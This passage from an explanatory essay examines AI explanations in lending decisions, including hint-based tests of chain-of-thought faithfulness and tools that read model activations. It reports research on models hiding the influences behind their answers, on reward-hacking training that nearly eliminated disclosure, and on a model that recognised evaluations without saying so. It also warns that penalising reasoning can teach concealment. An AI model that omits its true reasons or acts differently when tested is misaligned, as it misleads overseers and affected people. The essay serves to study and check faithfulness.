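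Two rights follow. People whom a company has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial explanation*, both to learn who should put things right and how, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. Everyone whose data the company uses has a right to an *updating explanation*, even if they have suffered no harm. Trust should change with the evidence, so they need new evidence to decide whether to keep trusting the company. Kim and Routledge compare this with the case of a patient who agreed to have tissue removed and should be able to refuse when researchers later want to use it. If the invented lender reused old loan applications to train a fraud model, the applicant would have a similar interest in being told.

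An untrustworthy lender can send explanations too. Suppose half of all lenders are trustworthy, and that 95 per cent of these and 90 per cent of the others send convincing letters. By Bayes' rule, a convincing letter raises the chance that a lender is trustworthy from 50 per cent to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent

A lender's letter of explanation is almost worthless as evidence that the lender is trustworthy, because nearly every lender can produce one. If auditors checked the letters against the lenders' models, and only 20 per cent of untrustworthy lenders passed, a pass would raise the chance that a lender is trustworthy to 83 per cent. Readiness to explain is therefore good evidence of trustworthiness only if someone can catch a false explanation. Kim and Routledge partly anticipate this. They suggest that the government could receive explanations on the public's behalf, and compare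 this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

The reliance on consent also limits the argument. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to an explanation loses much of its basis when an organisation does not need consent. A benefits agency does not need a parent's permission to check a claim, and a bank can freeze a suspicious account against its owner's wishes. Their argument therefore works best for services people can refuse, unlike Vredenburgh's, which is strongest for institutions they cannot avoid.

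Another objection is that some companies make their money by tracking and manipulating their users, so nobody could reasonably trust them even with an explanation. Kim and Routledge agree that explanations cannot fix this, but reply that people who learn what a company does with their data can at least trust it less. That would be a success under the definition used here, since better-placed trust may well mean less trust.

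### Experiments on reliance and error

If Rudin is right that people can find faults in models they can read, showing employees a readable model should help them notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how it weighted them, while others saw only the features and the predicted price.

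Participants who could see the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, they were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is evidence against assuming that a busy loan officer will catch more errors if the scorecard appears on the screen. It does not refute Rudin, whose examples include experts with time to study a model and its data.

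In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone (the last row of the table). Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The combination did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong (the second row).

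A later meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference. Buijsman's more recent review found much the same for most kinds of explanation. However, explanations may work well for a few tasks even if they make little difference on average, and most participants in such experiments have less training and less at stake than a bank's fraud team.

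Explanations can also make people trust a system that they would reject if they understood it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How Do I Fool You?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed different explanations of it to people with expertise in law and criminal justice. Some explanations mentioned race and gender, while others closely reproduced the model's decisions using only acceptable features. The misleading explanations raised trust nearly tenfold. The researchers who disguised discriminatory models from LIME and SHAP had tampered with the models, but here it was enough to choose an explanation that matched the model's decisions and not how it reached them.

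The experts sensibly distrusted a model that appeared to use race and trusted one that did not appear to. The explanation misled them, and reading it more carefully would not have prevented the mistake.

### Adding a hint to test stated reasons

A language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision. Many recent language models also write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and they may be one. But the model generates them in the same way as any other text, and fluent steps can leave out a factor that changed the answer.

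Researchers can test this without looking inside the model:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's part in the answer.

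The faithfulness rate is

answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it / all answers changed by the hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they rely on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers cannot take length as a sign that an explanation is faithful. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for a higher reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

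*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not do consistently better. Five of the six kinds of hint were added text, and the table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged each of these under two marking methods.

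| Hint | One AI judge | Keywords, then three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
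| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's view. The keyword search counted any reasoning that mentioned it, while the single judge checked whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention an expert and then present the answer as its own conclusion. Similarly, a refusal letter could mention a credit report without making clear that the report was the reason for the refusal.

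These percentages cover only answers that the hint changed. The five written hints changed the answer in about a third of their runs, so in roughly one run in ten the model changed its answer without acknowledging the hint. The rates also depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here and 39 per cent in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates are therefore poor evidence of how faithful a bank's own system would be, but every model in both studies sometimes left out something that had influenced its answer.

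The earlier conversation is the most worrying hint for a lender, because an applicant's file may contain a note that the bank refused them last year. If a language model bases its decision on that note but cites income and credit use in its explanation, the applicant will dispute those reasons instead of the earlier refusal.

Customers are also likely to see the less informative part of the text. Young searched the chains of thought and final answers separately for words that referred to the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a word search is a rough measure. Either way, a bank that forwards only the final answer may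 leave out the information a customer most needs.

### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves things out, and an incomplete one can still be true. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model more likely to write about the evidence for C, which then leads it to the answer. The written steps would correctly describe part of what happened, but the test would count them as unfaithful.

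The objection matters for research on how language models work, but it helps a lender much less, because American law does not let a lender omit a principal reason. If last year's refusal tipped the decision, a letter that correctly describes the applicant's income still omits the fact the applicant would want to dispute.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical test, which is whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its other answers. Other language models made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. The best explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. For example, a predictor that improved from 70 to 80 correct answers out of 100 would have corrected 10 of its 30 mistakes.

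Stated reasons therefore help people predict how a model will behave. An adviser who learned that a lender's model refused one applicant over a missed payment could better predict its decision on the next applicant. But even the best explanations left about two thirds of the mistakes uncorrected, and a reason that predicts well across many cases may still be wrong for a particular applicant. Similarly, race predicted the results of Rudin's reoffending model even though it was not one of the model's features.

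### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The newest models' written reasoning may be less informative than that of the models in these tests. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', and that the model could do many more tasks without writing one. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report this and similar concerns from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as still legible and informative.

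Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five indicators, including a model's scores on a range of faithfulness tests. They found that each indicator had been reported by at least one of the three companies, but no company had reported all five. The companies rely mainly on their own private tests, which outsiders find difficult to repeat. A bank buying a model would therefore struggle to compare suppliers on whether their models' stated reasons are true.

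Davies and Bearman also warn against penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, because this can teach it to leave out the objectionable part and keep the behaviour. For example, if a lender's model sometimes wrote that an applicant was probably a single mother, the lender might train it never to write such a sentence. The model might go on refusing loans to single mothers, and the lender would have lost the clearest sign that it was doing so.

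### Translating a model's internal activity into words

Researchers are trying to avoid relying on a model's written reasoning by reading its activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy describes a set of activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training improves both copies by rewarding accurate reconstruction, which is possible only if the description preserves information about the activations.

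The method can reveal things that the model's own text leaves out. The descriptions included user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some tests as tests, although its written reasoning did not mention this. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that such signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that in seven of those the model's own text contained none. The signs also appeared in about 4 per cent of ordinary conversations used for comparison, so a result only just above 5 per cent is hard to distinguish from a false alarm.

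A lender could use such a tool to check whether a language model that reads bank statements has inferred an applicant's sex. If it has, that would be a good reason to investigate but would not show discrimination, because a model can represent a fact without using it in the decision. The lender would still have to change the information that reveals the applicant's sex and see whether the result changed.

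The descriptions are themselves post-hoc explanations and may also be unfaithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Two models trained together could in principle learn wording that helps one reconstruct the other's numbers but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods, including other ways of reading activations.

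Anthropic's interpretability team studies how the company's models work internally. In December 2026, it announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it was prioritizing research that could help with safety within about 18 months, instead of concentrating on a complete account of how models work. The team expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their work without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

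Methods for translating a model's internal activity into text have improved enough that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider the methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey is writing about catching dangerous behaviour, where a false alarm may only take up some of an investigator's time. A letter telling an applicant why they were refused a loan has to be right in the individual case, so the team's caution applies at least as strongly there.

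### Fluent reasons in a bank

How safely a bank can use a language model depends on whether the model makes the decision or only describes it. If the bank uses the scorecard to refuse the applicant with 530 points and a language model to turn the three deductions into a polite letter, it already knows the true reasons. Software can check the letter against the calculation and block it if it cites a factor the scorecard does not count, such as a short credit history.

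If the language model itself reads the file and recommends a refusal, the bank has nothing comparable to check the letter against. American and European law both require the bank to report accurately what produced the refusal, and the model's own statement is weak evidence of that. The bank can get better evidence by adapting the hint test to its own files.

Suppose the bank resubmits 1,000 approved applications, changing only the time of application to after midnight. The model now refuses 40 of them, and the hour is mentioned in 10 of the 40 refusal letters. The faithfulness rate for this feature is 25 per cent, and the other 30 letters omit the fact that changed the result. The bank should then stop the model from using the hour, because correcting the letters would leave in place a rule that it may be unable to justify. It can also test a stated reason by changing the figure given as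 the reason in the letter. Such tests are easy to run, but they only find influences that someone has thought of testing.

The bank needs a different test for employees who review the model's recommendations. It can mix past cases with known outcomes into their work, including some where the recommendation is wrong, and show the written reasons to only half of the staff. If those who see the reasons accept more of both the correct and the wrong recommendations, the reasons are making employees more compliant without helping them find mistakes. The bank would then do better to show them the underlying documents, or to have them form their own view of a case before they see the model's recommendation.

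Customers cannot run any of these tests, and good prose is no reason to trust a letter more. They can use the parts they can check or hold the bank to. For example, a customer can compare "one missed payment in March" with a bank statement. If the bank promises to approve the loan once the applicant has paid off 667, and someone with authority has signed the promise, it matters much less whether a language model wrote it.
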